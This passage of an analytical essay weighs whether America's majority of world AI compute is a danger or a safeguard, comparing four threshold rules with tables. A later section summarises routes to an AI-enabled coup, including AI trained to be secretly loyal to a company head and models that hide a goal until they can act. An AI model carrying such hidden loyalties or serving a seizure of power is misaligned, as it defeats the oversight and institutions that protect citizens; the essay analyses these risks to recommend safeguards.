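The national lead is also a poor guide to any one project's strength, because competing companies divide American compute. AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced chips and China 15 percent, a lead of five to one. In its scenario, China pools 10 percent of the world total in one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. The lead between the largest projects is then at most two to one. If this is right, a country's ability to concentrate its compute can matter as much as its total.

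Courts limit what a president can do with private companies, and in 2026 Anthropic kept its two restrictions on military use despite an ultimatum from the Pentagon. But court cases take months, and a company may give in before a ruling. The courts are a better check on an open order to seize data centers than on quiet pressure applied to several companies at once.

Elections are the slowest check, and Hadshar warns that AI progress could be fast enough to leave them with little influence. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the leading developers' effective AI workforce grows about tenfold a year. At that rate it would grow a hundredfold between congressional elections and ten-thousandfold during one presidential term, so voters could be judging a government on decisions made under very different conditions. Hadshar adds that a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have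 less reason to care about its citizens' prosperity.

Rivalry between companies is the strongest of these replies, because it exists today and works even if officials behave badly and judges are slow. In a crisis, it would also be the first to come under threat, because the purpose of a consolidated national project is to end that rivalry.

Other countries also have some leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that even a single-digit share of the world's AI infrastructure could let a country do real damage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. Davidson notes that no country can make advanced chips alone. He suggests that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level, and that a determined leader could accept that loss in exchange for dominance. Foreign suppliers can make unified American action more expensive, but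 they might not be able to prevent it.

### A line crossed years ago

A more practical objection is that a warning based on a national majority comes too early and lasts too long to show when to act. In one monthly series, the American share first passed half in May 2022 and has stayed above half since September 2024, yet nothing resembling world domination has followed.

The best answer is that compute mattered much less in 2022, because AI did so little of the world's work. Suppose the United States does 25 percent of the work that people do, measured by its share of GDP, and 72 percent of the work that AI does, measured by its share of compute. If *a* is the fraction of all work done by AI, then

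American share of all work = 25% × (1 − a) + 72% × a

| Share of the world's work done by AI | American share of all work |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 5% | 27% |
| 25% | 37% |
| 53% | 50% |
| 75% | 60% |
| 100% | 72% |

On these assumptions, the American majority of compute becomes a majority of all work only when AI does a little over half of the world's work, by value. In 2026 AI does far less than that. Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI is still a long way from fully replacing an office worker, and Hadshar cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every human task by 2047. The calculation is crude, since American chips serve foreign customers and AI will change what different kinds of work are worth. But it explains why the United States could pass half of the world's AI compute without much consequence, and why the same share could matter a great deal later.

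The calculation still doesn't make the threshold a useful warning, though. If the danger depends on how much work AI does, a warning has to track that too, and a fixed share of compute doesn't. The calculation also doesn't show who directs the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. For the United States, that means explaining how competing companies, courts and elections would all fail as checks.

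### A majority as protection

Many writers on American compute think the majority is too fragile and want it to be larger. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. It argues that repression used to depend on people willing to carry it out, and that powerful AI could remove that limit. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, tighter export controls help democracies gain a lead of 12 to 24 months and set the rules for AI. In the other, China catches up using American chips and methods.

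Anthropic also argues that a close race would make companies and governments less careful about safety. It says only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese developers and with everyone else who buys chips. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want independent support for it.

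Some of that support comes from think tanks. Egan wants the United States to keep the most capable computing infrastructure under its control and supply partners with less advanced capacity. Her report presents this as a way to keep other countries from becoming dependent on China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues prefer a coalition of democracies that would build data centers together. They say democracies need to stay ahead but don't need a monopoly. Situational Awareness, an essay series from 2024, takes an earlier and more extreme position. It predicts that countries leading in AI could have economies that dwarf the rest within a decade, and that their lead could bring a decisive military advantage.

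Under these arguments, the American majority is a safeguard, and falling below half would be the warning sign. Both sides accept that compute gives power, but they disagree about whom to fear and, to some extent, about whether the country with the majority will stay democratic.

The US government came close to writing a majority into law with the short-lived AI diffusion rule of January 2025, under which companies that wanted to build freely abroad had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. According to Egan, the rule sorted countries into three groups. The closest allies had almost unrestricted access to chips, China and Russia had none, and a large middle group could import limited amounts. The rule also set security requirements for exporting the trained weights of advanced models.

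This rule required each company to keep at least half of its compute in the United States. That minimum had nothing to do with what share of the world total would be dangerous. The rule limited how fast compute could move abroad, but the share of world compute located in the United States could still have fallen below half. American companies owned between 78 and 85 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If all of them had kept exactly half at home, only about 39 to 43 percent of world compute would have been both American-owned and in the United States.

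The protective argument is supposed to benefit allies, but Egan reports a strong backlash from them because they saw the rule as an attempt to impose American preferences without consulting them. *Europe 2031* describes an ambitious European building program that would lower the American share by about 9 percentage points. Subtracting that from today's 72 percent leaves about 63 percent, so Europe could do a good deal to protect itself without ending the American majority.

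Another criticism is that a government would have to take more control of the country's compute to make a national lead useful. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, described control over computing as fairly widely distributed and warned that giving governments more authority over it would carry serious risks. Companies might capture the regulators, officials might use their power to suppress dissent, and attackers might take over any remote switch built to shut chips down. A government that centralizes American compute to keep ahead of China would remove the division of control that makes the American majority fairly safe. Dylan Patel summed up the dilemma by saying he trusted neither the government nor the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

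### How a small group could use a national majority

The danger that Anthropic describes in China could also arise in a democracy. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the same observation, that rulers have always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign and workers can strike. AI that replaced those people would take away their power to refuse. The paper describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could exploit this.

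The most direct route to a coup is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. In one of the paper's examples, a military buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Some of the robots would then obey an illegal order. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

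Loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might replace most of the research staff with obedient AIs and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would design the one after it, and the hidden loyalty could eventually reach military systems built from those models. Researchers have already made experimental models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it.

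The third route is exclusive access. If a few executives or officials kept the best models for themselves, they could plan, persuade, hack and design weapons with far more skilled labor than their opponents. The paper estimates that by 2030 one AI project might be able to run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level AI, if AI becomes as efficient as the brain. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so the copies would match 5 to 50 billion workers.

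None of these routes requires half of the world's compute, or even half of one country's. A project with 10 or 15 percent could be enough if its models were the best available or if the army depended on them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the risk is much higher with a single leading project than with several, because rival projects could detect or resist a plot. But they still see a serious danger with several, since executives or officials could misuse their existing positions. The argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the first two routes also depend on governments and armies putting such AI in charge of important work.

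The national majority matters here because someone who seized power in the United States could gain authority over more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute at once, while someone who did so in a country with 5 percent would control only that country. A new ruler with loyal AIs also might not face the courts and competing companies that limit a president. Davidson names a coup as one of the more likely ways for the United States to become coordinated enough to outgrow the world.

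A bigger American lead lowers the risk that China dominates, but it also raises the stakes of a coup in Washington or inside an American company. To be protective, a majority therefore also needs safeguards against a coup. The paper's recommendations would reduce that risk without giving up the lead. They include buying military AI from several suppliers, making sure no one person can command enough of it for a coup, and avoiding a single national AI project unless it is necessary to prevent something worse.

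### Four rules applied to the same figures

Whether the world has already crossed the threshold depends on which actor we count. The table applies four possible rules to estimates for the end of 2025.

| Rule: the threshold is crossed when… | Estimate | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| one country has more than half | United States: 68% by location, 78–85% by ownership | Yes |
| one owner has more than half | Google: 25% | No |
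| one user has more than half | OpenAI: 11% of running compute | No |
| one country has more than half and one authority directs enough of it | United States: majority, but no unified command | No |

Errors in the data are very unlikely to change any of these answers. For an answer to change, Google's actual share would have to be twice the estimate, or OpenAI's more than four times the estimate. The rules differ much more in how they would apply to future events.

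A threshold based on national share would have given a false alarm for most of the time since 2022. It would also miss the change that matters most, because the national share would stay the same if the government merged every American AI company.

The largest owner's share is easier to track, but ownership doesn't reliably show who controls the chips. A company with 55 percent of the world's chips would cross this threshold even if it rented nearly all of them to thousands of customers on long contracts. The threshold would not capture a government that gave orders to ten owners at once. It is also somewhat uncertain who owns what, because Epoch AI assigns chips to owners informally.

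Measuring the share held by **the largest user** comes closer to the original worry about AI labor. It would still miss the future that Dylan Patel predicts, in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have most of the world's compute. If they split 55 percent equally, each would have 27.5 percent and neither would cross the threshold, although their two chief executives would together control most of the world's AI workers.

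This rule could also flag a developer whose customers direct much of its compute. Suppose a company used 60 percent of the world's compute and spent half of it answering customers' requests. The company would choose the work for only 30 percent of the world's compute. Whether to count the other 30 percent depends on the danger being considered. Customers' decisions limit what the company's leaders can do with that compute, but a model with bad goals or a hidden loyalty would still have them when working for any customer.

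**National share with unified command** fits the reasoning behind the threshold best because it requires both a majority and a decision-maker. The United States has 72 percent of world compute, so an authority would need to direct about 69 percent of American compute to control half of the world total. The power to block exports or delay a model's release wouldn't count, because a veto doesn't determine what the chips are used for. Relevant evidence would include orders that assign data centers to government work, a merger of the leading developers, or one body that decides which projects get compute.

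Some cases show how much the rules differ. In all of them, 72 percent of the world's compute is assumed to be in the United States.

| Case | National share | Largest owner | Largest user | National share with unified command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two American developers each use 27.5% of world compute | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| An American cloud company owns 55% and rents it to many customers | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
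| Washington directs three-quarters of the compute in the United States, which many firms still own and operate | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed |
| The head of a project with 15% plans a coup | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed until the coup succeeds |

The rule that includes unified command is the only one that distinguishes the third case from ordinary competition. It could still raise a false alarm if Congress put most American data centers under one authority during a war, with close oversight and an end date. Even then, it would be reasonable to look more closely at who was in charge.

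It fails worst in a coup, when evidence of unified command would arrive too late to use. A firm threshold of half also misses concentrations of compute just below it. In Hadshar's scenario, a proposed merger would give one company 60 percent of the compute that trains and runs American AI systems. If those systems used between 72 and 82 percent of the world's compute, the company would have 43 to 49 percent of the total. It would stay below the threshold on every test except the national one, even though its AIs would already be shaping the government's decisions.

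A national majority is therefore better understood as a condition that makes other events more dangerous than as a threshold itself. While the United States holds a majority, a merger of leading developers or a government takeover could put half of the world's compute under one authority in a single step, which could not happen in a country with 10 percent. This is a reason to watch the largest American projects well before any of them reaches half of the world's compute, especially if one also has a long lead in software or a central role in the military.
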